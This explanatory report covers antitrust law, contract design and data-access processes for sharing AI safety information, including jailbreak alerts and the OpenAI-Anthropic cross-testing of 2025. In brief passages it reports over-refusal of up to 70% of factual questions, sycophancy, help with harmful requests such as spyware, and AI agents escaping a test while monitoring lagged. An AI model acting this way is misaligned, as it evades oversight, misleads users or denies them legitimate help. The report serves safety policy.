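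The same section of the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first send the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The DOJ would have to keep the notice from the public.

A company that receives information keeps its own protection only if it uses the information for a security purpose and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. A rival's safeguard team would therefore have to keep Corran's material away from product and sales staff.

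If someone sues, the company claiming the exemption must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The case is not dismissed automatically, so the company should keep a record of why it shared each item. The protection for exchanging information does not cover price fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanging price or cost data.

Under Section 4, the attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law, even if the companies acted in good faith. The attorney general would have to show that the conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. This might cover an agreement to delay a model that improves cyber defences.

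The bill has no expiry date, so standing agreements would avoid the trouble they have had with the 2015 Act. But it would not address Corran's other legal worries. A claimant in a negligence case could still demand the alert, because the secrecy provision covers only notices to the DOJ.

### What happened to it in the defence bill

Reports from September differ on the proposal's status. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. That wording suggests that the exemption was no longer secure.

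Both accounts have the exemption reaching a draft, but neither shows whether it is still there. The defence bill remained in dispute on 5 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Corran should treat the exemption as a proposal that, like the FRONTIER Act, will need reintroducing if this Congress does not pass it.

### Whether developers need an exemption

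Schnabel and Crane base much of their argument on distillation. Chinese companies deceptively gain access to American models, collect large numbers of answers and train their own models on them. Each American company sees only part of such a campaign. If the companies compared account details, network addresses and prompts (scrambled to show matches without revealing the text), they could recognise the whole campaign.

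Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it. He also testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

His account fits the Hindustan Times report of companies sharing information to detect copying. A joint response would be legally riskier than sharing information. A court might call an agreement to ban the same customers a boycott, and an agreement to offer new models only to trusted customers at first a restriction of output. Yet a company that restricts its model alone achieves little if the copier can use a competitor's comparable model.

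The bill might not remove every doubt about a joint response either. Its protection for exchanges excludes boycotts, so companies planning a shared ban might have to treat it as a coordinated limit on use and notify the DOJ. They would also have to prove that protecting their own sales was at most an insubstantial part of their purpose, which could be difficult because distillation takes customers from them.

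Schnabel and Crane argue that legal uncertainty also stops useful work on a smaller scale. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a competitor's model may give up rather than wait for a lawyer's review, and start-ups have even fewer lawyers to ask. Agency guidance would help, but it would not protect anyone from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Schnabel and Crane have a stake in the outcome because they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill.

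Most of the opposition came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development and a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Large companies can afford to comply with new rules that would keep smaller ones out, and an exemption would then let the large ones stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, raised a similar objection.

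Former officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it withdrew the guidelines, said existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division at the same time, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, and that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

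OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed with Amodei, saying that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He may be right about those talks without contradicting Meserole, because discussing safety is easier to defend than jointly cutting off customers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of independent antitrust experts specifically about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a statutory exemption but thought that guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One said that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

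Much of this opposition is to coordinated delays, which the bill puts in the same section as simple exchanges of information. The case against exempting delays is fairly strong, since competitors who slow down together may be protecting their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they are. The case against exempting alerts is much weaker. If Kanter is right that the law already permits alerts, a narrow exemption would do little harm to competition and would reassure the lawyers who now advise against sending them. The agencies could issue guidance more quickly, but they can also withdraw it, as they did in 2024.

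Ferguson's concern about smaller companies applies to alerts too. The Forum has no start-ups among its members, so a warning shared only with members gives the largest developers an advantage over everyone else. A hub can reduce that risk by admitting any developer that meets its security requirements, or by sending a version of each alert to non-members.

Private lawsuits are harder to assess. Mondaq warns that aggressive plaintiffs may sue AI companies over safety measures that regulators would accept, and a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Neither that analysis nor Schnabel and Crane cite a lawsuit over an exchange of AI safety information. A plaintiff would struggle to show that a technical alert harmed competition if the alert left out prices, customers and release dates.

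## Writing and running a standing agreement

Corran can lawfully warn its rivals about the jailbreak, and Ashby can warn other laboratories about its label printer, but neither wants to negotiate terms when it has an urgent warning to send. Whoever drafts a standing agreement has to decide in advance who takes part, what they share, what recipients may do with it, and how the agreement changes or ends.

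Two agreements show how other organisations have decided. Under the first, MHRA, the British medicines regulator, and SHOT, the British transfusion safety scheme, share reports of transfusion reactions and errors. The public copy is an unsigned final draft from August 2018, but MHRA described the agreement as in place in the 2023 letter that released it, *FOI 23/720*. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the second in March 2025, after a year's work on its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum has published descriptions of the agreement but apparently not the contract.

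| | MHRA and SHOT | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | A regulator and a safety scheme | Six AI developers |
| Material | Transfusion reports, including patient identifiers | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Permitted uses | Regulation for MHRA, patient safety for SHOT | Nine, all tied to safety or security |
| New uses | Consult data protection officers; commercial use also needs written consent | Not published |
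| Onward disclosure | Original provider must consent in writing | Not published |
| Notice of a security breach | Within 48 hours | Not published |
| Liability | None for indirect losses | Not published |
| Amendment | Both parties sign a revised agreement | Not published |
| Exit | One month's notice, or at once after any breach | Not published |
| Data after exit | Recipient destroys it and confirms in writing | Not published |

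### Parties and scope

The parties clause sets out who is bound by the agreement and who can join later. If the 31 hospitals in Ashby's group signed with each other in pairs, they would need 465 contracts. With a single agreement and a one-page joining form, a new hospital needs only one signature, provided the existing members have agreed in advance to accept anyone who meets the entry conditions. If they haven't, each newcomer needs every member's consent, and a company could use its vote to keep out a competitor.

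The clause also has to distinguish the organisation that wrote a report from the one that passes it on. MHRA and SHOT define the "data provider" as the organisation that originates the data and supplies them to the recipient. When a hospital files a report with MHRA, and SHOT then reads it, the provider could be either the hospital or MHRA. The ownership clause treats MHRA as the provider. Under another clause, MHRA need not offer the provider a way to opt out, which makes sense only if the provider is a hospital or an individual. A researcher who wants the report cannot tell from the contract alone whose written consent to get. Defining three separate roles (contributor, hub and recipient) would avoid the problem.

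When a large company signs an agreement, "party" can cover thousands of people. Corran will want its contract to name the safeguard teams that receive its material, so that a rival's sales staff are not entitled to it. MHRA and SHOT handle this by each keeping a register of authorised users.

The scope clause sets out what staff may send without asking a lawyer. MHRA and SHOT define "data" circularly, as whatever they share under the agreement, and several of their definitions depend on "the Project", which they never define. This probably causes them little trouble because the reports all arrive through one online system. Ashby's group has no such system, and a definition like this would not help a transfusion manager decide whether to send an alert about a faulty refrigerator.

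The Forum's three categories are more useful. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Corran's jailbreak clearly belongs in the first category. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to place. The agents' ability to escape a test would count as autonomy, but an account of why OpenAI's monitoring took so long to catch them might not fit anywhere. The published categories describe models and attackers and do not mention incidents or near misses as such. To find gaps like this, drafters can ask two people separately whether each of the last ten incidents is in scope, then revise the wording wherever they disagree.

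The agreement's scope also has to cover whether sharing is optional or required. The Forum's agreement is voluntary. Ashby's group could require an alert within one working day of confirming a fault that other laboratories are likely to have, and leave everything else optional. If the contract doesn't specify whether sharing is required, each member can assume that the duty falls on somebody else.

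### Permitted uses and onward disclosure

According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use what they receive for:

- threat detection and security
- safe development of models
- incident response planning
- model evaluations
- safeguards
- safety research
- internal safety guidance
- monitoring and detection systems
- vulnerability assessments.

Most of these are explicitly limited to safety or security purposes. The limit is hardest to apply to safe model development, which includes generating training data to fix known safety gaps. A developer that trains its model to resist jailbreaks reported by a rival makes its product safer, but the product may also sell better, and nobody could separate the two benefits. Reports on capabilities are more tempting to misuse, because an account of how a rival got its model to perform a dangerous task may show how to get better performance from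 any model. Corran could ask for this wording: "The recipient may use the material to test and improve safeguards. It may not use it to improve a model's performance at other tasks, or to plan products, prices or releases." The second sentence of that wording also helps with competition law.

Shared data tends to be put to new uses even when the organisations are not commercial rivals. Because MHRA and SHOT share a reporting system, SHOT gained access to the mailing list of people who file reports, which MHRA had collected for regulation. SHOT uses the list to send newsletters and surveys and to advertise its symposium. The parties sensibly described this practice in the contract and made SHOT responsible for getting each person's consent first. If the contract had instead relied on a purpose clause as broad as the Royal Free's, readers could not have seen from it that the list had a new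 use.

MHRA and SHOT also bar each other from linking the data to outside datasets without consent, and from using the data to identify people unless the reporting work requires it. The equivalent in Corran's group would be a promise not to try to work out which company sent an anonymous report, including by comparing information with other members.

Onward disclosure means passing shared data to people outside the agreement. MHRA and SHOT's rule that each release needs written consent is reasonable for a researcher who wants patient-level reports, but it would be a nuisance if it applied to the company that hosts a member's email. The clause should therefore list the outsiders who can receive data without fresh consent, such as contractors bound by the same terms and, in Ashby's case, the supplier of the label-printing software.

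Organisations can use labels to set many of the limits on passing material on. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention from cybersecurity, red material stays with the people who received it, amber can go to others in their organisation who need it, green can go to the wider professional community, and clear can go to anyone. Ashby would mark its alert clear and its investigation file red. Without labels, careful recipients hold back alerts that others should see, and careless ones forward confidential files.

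Some disclosures are beyond the parties' control. The agreement between MHRA and SHOT exempts anything that a court, regulator or freedom of information law obliges a recipient to release, and the agreement itself became public that way. A company considering a public body as its hub should ask how those laws apply to what the company sends.

### Security, retention and liability

If an agreement promises only "appropriate security", each side can interpret that differently. MHRA and SHOT require the recipient to meet the provider's security standard. The recipient can do this by adopting the provider's policies, showing an independent certificate or letting the provider check its controls. A small hospital that cannot afford certification could adopt the provider's policies instead.

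If data leaks, the responsible party must tell the data provider and both organisations' data protection officers as soon as practicable, and within 48 hours. The officers then decide whether to inform the Information Commissioner's Office. UK law allows 72 hours from discovery to report a breach, so they could have only a day left. For a working jailbreak, 48 hours is far too slow. Corran needs a telephone call within an hour or two, because every developer with the same weakness will have to start blocking the method at once.

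The retention period is how long a recipient keeps the data while the agreement is running. MHRA and SHOT's contract renews automatically every year and sets no retention period, so it gives no date by which anyone must delete a report. Separate limits for each kind of material work better than a single limit. Recipients can keep Ashby's alert for as long as anyone uses the software. They could delete Corran's prompts 30 days after fixing the flaw, but keep a short description so they can recognise the method if it is used again.

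The liability clause sets out who pays if a warning is wrong or a secret gets out. MHRA and SHOT supply data "as is", without promising that the data are accurate or complete. Terms like these make early warnings possible. If Ashby had to guarantee its alert, its managers would wait for the investigation to finish before sending it, while other laboratories went on printing labels in the wrong order. Neither MHRA nor SHOT can claim indirect losses from the other, but each remains liable for fraud and for death or injury caused by its negligence.

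That exclusion suits honest mistakes better than leaks. If a rival leaked Corran's safeguard design, Corran would mostly lose future business, which the rival could argue is an indirect loss. Corran should ask for little or no liability for errors in material that a member shares in good faith, and substantial liability for misuse or disclosure. Neither term binds injured patients or other outsiders, who can still sue.

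### Changing the terms and leaving

MHRA and SHOT must both sign a new version to amend their agreement. With 31 hospitals, the same rule would mean that one slow legal department could hold up any change. Ashby's group could let the hub update contact lists and security standards by giving notice, and let three-quarters of members change most other terms. Members who object could leave.

Permitted uses need more protection than that. If a majority can widen them, the group could later allow insurers to read an investigation file that a hospital shared for safety purposes. Any new use should apply only to material shared after the change, unless the contributor agrees otherwise.

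Either MHRA or SHOT can leave on a month's notice, or immediately after "any breach". Read literally, that would allow one to leave because the other sent a notice an hour late. Most groups would do better to suspend a member while it fixes a breach, and to keep immediate termination for serious breaches. The draft's definition of the agreement's term refers to a section 10.1, but the document stops at section 9. One clause also keeps every provision "in full force" after the agreement ends, while another limits sharing to the agreement's duration. The duty of confidentiality is presumably meant to survive, and a list of surviving clauses would have made that clear.

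A recipient that leaves the agreement must destroy the data and confirm in writing that it has done so. Each party owns the results it derives from the data and gives the other a permanent licence to use them for education and research, subject to approval by the principal investigator (at SHOT, its medical director). SHOT could therefore keep what it learned from the individual reports after destroying them.

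This distinction matters even more in AI. A developer can delete a rival's prompts, but if it has already trained a model to refuse them, it cannot easily undo that training, and doing so would be undesirable. Corran's contract should let recipients keep any safeguard they have improved. It should also prevent a departing member from withdrawing an alert, since the danger remains after the member leaves.

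### What the Forum's members have shared

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the Forum's agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The Forum's May brief said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member companies, but described none of them.

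Neither account contains any numbers, so outsiders cannot measure the agreement's effect. They cannot tell whether the six companies exchanged five items or five thousand, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The Forum could publish a few annual figures without exposing anyone's secrets: the number of items shared in each category, the number of members that contributed, the median time from discovery to alert, and the number of alerts that led a recipient to change something. With only six members, it would have to avoid monthly figures or very small totals, which members could trace to a company.

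### ASIAS, a hub that airlines joined

Aviation has a longer record. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, and a few of those airlines started Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The airlines had reason to be nervous about giving the programme recordings of how their aircraft had flown and confidential reports in which staff admit to safety violations, because the FAA had the power to punish them. FAA (2020) told Congress that participants were unwilling to share sensitive data until rules for protecting and de-identifying the data were in place.

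The solution was a hub outside the regulator. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research centre for FAA, holds the data. The process has five steps:

1. An airline signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE that covers how each side collects, stores, uses and passes on data.
2. The airline removes details that identify its crew or the company before sending anything. The programme also strips out identifiers such as the aircraft's registration number.
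3. An executive board authorises each study. Its members come from FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions.
4. MITRE analyses the combined data. Each airline can compare its own record with an anonymous industry average.
5. Findings go to joint safety teams of government and industry, which decide what to change. ASIAS then monitors whether the change worked.

The programme's principles allow the data to be used only to find and reduce systemic safety problems, and forbid punitive use. The FAA applied these limits to its own staff. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that most of the inspectors who oversee airlines never saw the confidential data.

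ASIAS grew from 11 member airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, when its data covered 95% of flights by the larger carriers. By September 2020 it had 41 airlines, but coverage had reached 99%, according to DOT OIG (2021). Coverage is the better measure of participation, because mergers reduce the number of members without removing any flights from the data. Over the same period, the stock of flight recordings grew from under a million to more than 31 million.

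Trust probably explains only part of this. Mwendwa (2021), writing at MITRE, says in *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* that trust in American aviation took decades to build. But after a Colgan Air crash in 2009, the FAA also publicly urged airlines to set up the voluntary reporting and recording programmes that feed ASIAS, and a regulator's encouragement is hard to ignore.

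The effect on safety is harder to establish than the growth. In one early study, analysts investigated a rise in false or excessive terrain warnings in cockpits over Northern California, then used the findings to locate other places with the same problem. FAA developed a safety measure to reduce the warnings. But in 2013 DOT OIG found that only five of the 76 safety measures the main joint team had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. Mwendwa cites an 83% fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, which he credits to new technology and regulation as well as cooperation. ASIAS started only at the end of that period, so it cannot account for much of the fall.

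A hub can also hold a great deal of data and still leave a danger in place. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor, though it does not name ASIAS. According to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*, FAA had been told about the risk of such a collision and had several chances to identify it, while the army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. NTSB also recommended that FAA notify everyone involved in a near miss while the relevant data still exist.

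The bar on punishment did not protect all aviation workers either. FedScoop reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that many people had been afraid to talk to the agency's investigators. She had made people at a hearing promise not to retaliate, but retaliation happened anyway.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's exchange for cyber threats has had more trouble. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 under a 2015 cybersecurity law. It passes technical signs of attacks, and measures to counter them, directly between participants' computers. Joining is free. Federal agencies sign one standing agreement, and everyone else signs terms of use. Those who want access to a third, smaller collection sign a further agreement. The figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber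 Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

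Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which DHS OIG blames on CISA's weak efforts to recruit and keep members. Volume collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. The Record reports that the agency withdrew over unspecified security concerns.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on one member, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. That is about 4.4 million indicators in each, so the total of 10.3 million probably counts the same indicators twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, somewhat more than the year before.

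The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or nearly $10,000 for each participant in 2024. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a joint review by seven inspectors general, was more favourable and concluded that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024. It mainly examined whether agencies had followed the law, and it too found that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive indicators.

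### Problems that appear after signing

**Members who receive but do not contribute.** A 2020 DHS OIG review attributed the limited quality of AIS data partly to how few participants were sending any. CISA officials reported that some federal agencies were reluctant to spend resources on preparing indicators for outsiders, while others felt unable to produce any that would be new and useful to the wider community.

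ASIAS deals with this by making the main benefit depend on the member's own data. An airline that sends no recordings has nothing to compare with the industry average. Members still contributed selectively. In 2013, 39 of the 44 airlines sent reports from pilots but only four sent reports from cabin crews, mostly because the others had no reporting programme for cabin crews. The high coverage suggests that the incentive works, though the FAA's encouragement may have contributed as much.

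Corran's group cannot copy this completely, because withholding an alert from a company that never contributes would endanger that company's users. It can reserve extras, such as shared test datasets and votes on new studies, for members that contribute. It should also track how much of its data comes from its largest contributor. In 2021 AIS had a healthy volume of data, but it would have lost nine-tenths of it if one contributor had left.

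**Participants can receive too much material of too little use.** CISA was sharing more indicators by 2020, but DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving their quality, and MeriTalk reports that the indicators needed more context. In March 2022 CISA began attaching a score to each indicator so that participants could filter out the doubtful ones. Participants have since told CISA that picking out what matters to their own industry is a bigger problem than the volume.

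There is little evidence that the scores helped. The ten participants who responded to DHS OIG's 2025 review found AIS useful, but the inspectors had approached 135, and organisations that had given up on the system were unlikely to have responded. The Forum's remedy is a narrow scope, which it argues keeps the material relevant to the teams that receive it, but it gives no figures that would let others check this.

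Ashby's group could test its alerts with little effort. Each alert would list which laboratories need to act, what they should do and by when, and each laboratory would reply that it had found the fault, did not have it or could not tell. After a year the hub would know how many alerts had mattered. If most replies were "could not tell", it would know that the alerts were badly written.

**Use beyond the stated purpose.** Pressure to use shared data for other purposes often comes from people with good reasons. In a DOT OIG survey, 74% of the responding FAA inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS thought that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight of airlines. FAA promised in 2009 to make trends available to the staff who write inspection guidance, and later postponed this to December 2015. In 2021 DOT OIG found that inspectors still had no access to national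 trends.

FAA kept its agreement with the airlines, so inspectors did not get information that might have shown them where to look. DOT OIG proposed giving them combined, de-identified trends, which would not expose any one airline. This seems the right approach to most similar requests. The hub would make a separate product for the new user, the contributors' board would approve it, and the underlying records would stay where they are. FAA did not try this, so it is unknown whether airlines would have shared less if inspectors had received the trends.

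The hub should log who opens what, and members should be able to ask what happened to their material, because a written list of permitted uses isn't enough to detect misuse. Otherwise, a developer that suspects a rival of using its reports to improve a product will have no evidence and will probably stop sending them.

A standing agreement can leave out smaller organisations. Pooled data are especially valuable to operators that generate too little data of their own to see their risks, as the business aviation association NBAA points out. But ASIAS began with airlines, and in March 2013 it had data from only two corporate operators and two flight schools. Some small aircraft were too old or too costly to fit with recorders. Several aircraft types that each made at least 100,000 flights a year were missing from the recordings.

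Recruitment helped membership grow. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) describes an eight-month campaign that brought in the first business operators. NHTSA (2016) reported 20 corporate and business operators by 2016, and the FAA counted 98 in 2020. AIS, by contrast, was free and open to small companies throughout its decline. Open membership evidently isn't enough if nobody recruits companies or shows them how to use what they receive.

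The Forum started sharing with six of the largest developers. In February 2026 it announced plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on those plans. Corran's group could admit smaller developers in two stages. Any developer that signs short confidentiality terms would receive alerts, and those that also pass a security check would receive working methods.

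Small organisations admitted to a hub may not find its analysis useful. Mwendwa warns that when large organisations supply most of the data, their records can hide patterns that matter to small ones. A hub with a few very large members should therefore also analyse the smaller members' data separately, provided there are enough smaller members to keep each one anonymous.

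## Running case-by-case approvals

Ashby's standing agreement lets it warn other laboratories but does not cover patients' names. The research team that wants to know whether the label-printing fault harmed patients at other hospitals needs those patients' records, so it has to apply for them. Corran faces a similar request when an outside group asks to test one of Corran's unreleased models.

### What each step can catch

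Suppose the research team asks for three years of transfusion records, linked to what happened to each patient in the following month.

1. The team applies. It lists the data it wants, the question it hopes to answer and everyone who will handle the records. Reviewers may find that published figures already answer the question, or that the team has asked for home addresses when it only needs to know which hospital treated each patient. Under a standing agreement, nobody looks again at data fields that the parties chose years ago.
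2. A case officer checks the purpose and the legal basis. The team's ethics approval may cover a different study, or a company may be paying for the work and expecting to use the results commercially. A standing agreement lists permitted uses but usually leaves the recipient to judge whether a new project fits them.
3. A data access committee reviews the request. Its members might include doctors, a data protection specialist and patients. They can notice risks in this particular combination of data. If a small hospital had only two transfusion reactions in a year, a table of results by hospital could identify both patients.
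4. The committee sets conditions. It could forbid the team to publish any count below ten, or require it to tell hospitals at once if it finds patients who still need treatment. Standing terms have to suit every release, so they rarely go into this much detail.
5. The holder releases the data or gives supervised access, in which the team works on the records inside a system that the holder controls. Just before access starts, the holder checks again who is on the team, in case someone has since left for a drug company.
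6. The holder audits the team and confirms deletion. An audit can reveal that somebody copied the records to a laptop or began a second study with them. The approval also has an end date, which forces a decision about what happens to the data, unlike MHRA and SHOT's self-renewing agreement.

Until the audit, reviewers depend heavily on what the applicant tells them.

### NHS England's service

For national data, the team would apply to NHS England's Data Access Request Service. The process starts with an enquiry, and some enquiries end there because published data meet the need. Staff then make a preliminary assessment, including an estimate of the cost and waiting time. According to NHS England's *I want to make an application to access data*, a team with a novel or contentious project may get early advice on whether it is likely to succeed.

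After a customer formally applies, NHS England matches its checks to the complexity and risk of the request. Requests for data from family doctors may need a further review by a group that advises on behalf of the profession. If the application passes, both sides sign an agreement for that request, and staff take account of patients' objections before they produce the data. If the agreement expires without renewal, customers who hold a copy of the data must delete it and complete a certificate of destruction, but those who worked inside NHS England's secure data environment don't have to delete anything.

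Applicants may wait longer than NHS England measures. It starts counting time against its service levels only once it has accepted an application after an initial review, and it pauses the count when it needs more detail or when another body has to approve something. If a team spent two months on its enquiry and a month answering questions, those three months wouldn't count. NHS England's guidance to applicants doesn't give a standard number of days or summarise its audit findings. Applicants can appeal against a refusal or against a low priority that causes delay.

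Committee review is also limited when some members cannot see the legal advice behind an application. NHS England's *AGD minutes 23 February 2023* (2023) record an advisory group's discussion of an application that involved sending data to the United States. NHS England's lawyers had written privileged advice on the transfer, which the NHS England staff in the group could read but the independent advisers could not. The group supported the application and recorded the problem. The independent advisers were consulted partly to check the legal basis, but they had to accept it largely on trust.

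### How many requests succeed

Clinical trial repositories publish fuller figures. One of them, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, lets researchers apply for data on individual patients and listed 3,072 studies in April 2024. Its *Metrics* page tracks the 757 proposals it had received since May 2013.

| Stage | Entered | Passed | Turned away | Applicant withdrew, stopped replying or rejected the terms | In progress |
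|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checks | 757 | 593 | 26 | 134 | 4 |
| Independent panel | 593 | 484 | 91 | 17 | 1 |
| Signing the contract | 484 | 384 | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| Preparing the data | 384 | 374 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Slightly under half of the proposals led to data that were ready to use. Reviewers turned away 117, though they advised some applicants to revise and resubmit. Applicants dropped nearly twice as many, 222. Some had presumably lost their funding or found other data, so the figures don't prove that the process discouraged them. The proposals lost at the contract stage are harder to excuse, because the panel had already approved the research.

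For proposals submitted in 2021, the initial checks took two months on average, the panel's review one month, the contract 1.4 months and preparing the data 0.7 months. The repository gives a total time for only four proposals, with an average of 5.5 months. Applicants can greatly shorten the contract stage by accepting the standard terms.

At the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, an independent group decides on requests for companies' clinical trial data. Johnson & Johnson, which sponsored about 95% of the trials available there, uses YODA as its review panel. The Publication Plan's *Successes and challenges in data sharing* (2020) reported that YODA offered data from 350 trials and had granted 117 requests, which used three trials each on average.

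YODA's median response time for inquiries is 15 days, according to the data statement in *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, a drug trial report. Getting the data can take far longer. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that YODA told the research team in March 2021 that data they wanted had become available. The team applied and received the data in October.

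### Sending the analysis to the records

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, avoids some of these decisions by never giving researchers the records. Researchers write their analysis code using dummy data. The platform runs the code on the real records and gives them only results that have passed a check.

Every member of the team must still sign a data access agreement, and the platform has policies on which methods researchers may use and which results they may take out. OpenSAFELY's *Information Governance (IG)* requires anyone who suspects a data security incident to stop all processing and wait for instructions. The platform began with research on COVID-19, but a 2025 legal direction extended it to all aspects of healthcare, so it could now be open to a transfusion study.

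Reviewers have less to decide when they approve such a study, because the university won't hold a copy of the data. They don't need to inspect its servers or ask how it will destroy the data afterwards. They can concentrate on whether the question is worth asking, who is asking it and whether the results could identify anyone.

The method works for questions that a program can answer by counting. The research team could use it to count the patients who reacted badly after receiving mislabelled blood, but Ashby's interviews with its staff need a human reader. Corran could similarly let a rival submit a program that searches Corran's transcripts for attempts to switch off monitoring. Corran would run the program and send back the totals.

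### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

AI developers also grant access case by case, though usually to a model and its answers. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models through the public API, which software developers use to send prompts to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to the public.

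Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. The models kept the safeguards they had learned in training. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, explain that Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could see Claude's reasoning and published extracts from it (OpenAI, 2025).

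Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as developing spyware. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned".

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were good at protecting secrets in their instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

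Neither company presents these results as a precise ranking. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6% of transcripts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings of this kind. Both published their reports on 27 August, and Anthropic removed dangerous details from its examples.

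OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the effort involved. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought standard tools would make them easier. Anthropic reported a substantial logistical burden and expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. It saw more promise in publishing its tests for anyone to use, which requires no approval from a rival if the model being tested is already public.

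### The contract they discussed in 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic worked with their lawyers on a binding contract for more tests of each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. Under the terms reported in Rai (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, each company would have API access to the other's commercially available models, and neither would retain the other's data from the tests. Such a contract could replace the separate permission of 2025 with a standing agreement, but only for models already on sale, so it would not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

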